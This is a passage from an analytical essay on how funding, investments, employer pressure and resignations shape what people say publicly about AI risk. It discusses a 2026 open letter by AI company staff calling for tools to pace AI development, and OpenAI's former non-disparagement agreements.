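A funder can also affect the debate through the groups it doesn't support. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accused funders in effective altruism, a movement with close links to Open Philanthropy, of refusing to back public campaigns for a pause because they want to keep their influence inside AI companies. Her cause stands to gain from the accusation, which is hard to verify, but the kind of selection she describes would be effective because nobody at a funded group has to hide anything if people with awkward opinions never get a grant.

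Some of the evidence about AI and security comes from sources with similar funding ties. Transformer shares its main funder with two of the think tanks it wrote about. Moskovitz also backs Good Ventures, which helped pay for Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. These ties are not a reason to reject the work, and readers know about them only because the recipients disclosed them.

### Investors and contractors

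People who want faster development and fewer rules have financial interests too. David Sacks was a venture capitalist when Trump appointed him as his AI adviser. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against SB 1047. Michael Kratsios, whom Trump chose to run the White House science office, had been an executive at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon.

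These appointments look mostly like selection. Trump wanted people who opposed regulating AI, and technology investors had been saying for years that they did. The appointments can be explained without assuming that Sacks or Krishnan secretly favors regulation. But choosing advisers who already agree can narrow the advice a president hears as much as having advisers who hide their disagreement.

Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a defence contractor, when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper's advice on military supply chains suited his company, but its opposition to a government superintelligence project did not, since such a project would have needed enormous amounts of training data, Scale's main product.

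If Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund bets on his predictions, he loses money when he is wrong, which is a reason to think he believes them. It is a much weaker reason to accept the policies he recommends, because a government that spent trillions on chips and power stations would probably enrich anyone who had already bought shares in the companies that supply them. Fund managers also earn fees from investors, and a famous essay helps attract investors.

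Wang's and Aschenbrenner's interests are evidence of a motive, but not evidence that either man doubts what he wrote. People often buy shares, found companies and take jobs because of what they already believe.

Dates can sometimes show whether a concern came before the financial interest in voicing it. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was demonstrably false to call the fear of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The timing is strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't explain why a particular executive mentions it in a particular week.

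### Over a thousand signatures

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, introduced an interview with Soares by observing that the public had moved on from extinction and now used AI to plan children's birthday parties. Another explanation for silence, unrelated to careers, is that people get used to things.

Four months later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,200.

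According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory; and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. This is strong evidence that some people who work for AI companies are willing to talk publicly about losing control of AI.

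Signing the statement took more courage at some companies than at others. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, and that Sam Altman said in an interview the same day that the industry might have to pace development. A junior researcher at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her company's leadership. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't respond immediately, so signatures from their staff are better evidence that people will speak publicly without their employer's clear approval.

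The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called the wording masterful. The signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown". They also didn't spell out the full threat to human existence, though Mowshowitz wished they had. Some signers may have feared that threat most, and leaving it out may have helped over a thousand people agree on the text.

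This is selective emphasis again, though not quite the kind Soares complained about. The signers named loss of control and didn't substitute terrorism for it, but they didn't say how badly it might end.

The comments on the statement's website suggest that nobody imposed a common script. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, but he also wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, which an employer scripting the comments would probably have deleted.

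The signatures can't show what the other employees think. Some didn't see the statement, some disagreed with it, and some may have agreed but worried about their careers. A list experiment at Google or Meta could estimate the size of that last group.

### People who left

Resignations come closest to the last column of the table, because a person who has left a company no longer has to please it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders for some time, so his employer knew his opinion before the public did.

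OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the restriction. These agreements are the clearest evidence of pressure to conceal in any of the cases here, because the company put the financial penalty in writing.

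Even so, people who resign over safety don't represent those who stay very well. They were probably the most worried to begin with, and many contented employees would have nothing dramatic to reveal if they left. People who leave also take on new professional interests. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as more careful, and Kokotajlo started an organisation that forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

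The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would make a better sample, because they endorsed the same text while they still had their jobs. Within a few years many of them will have moved to rival companies, government or work unrelated to AI. A researcher could record what they say now and compare it with what they say after they move. If those who leave the industry soon start using the word "extinction", their jobs probably kept them from using it before. If they keep saying much the same thing, they may have meant the careful wording all along.
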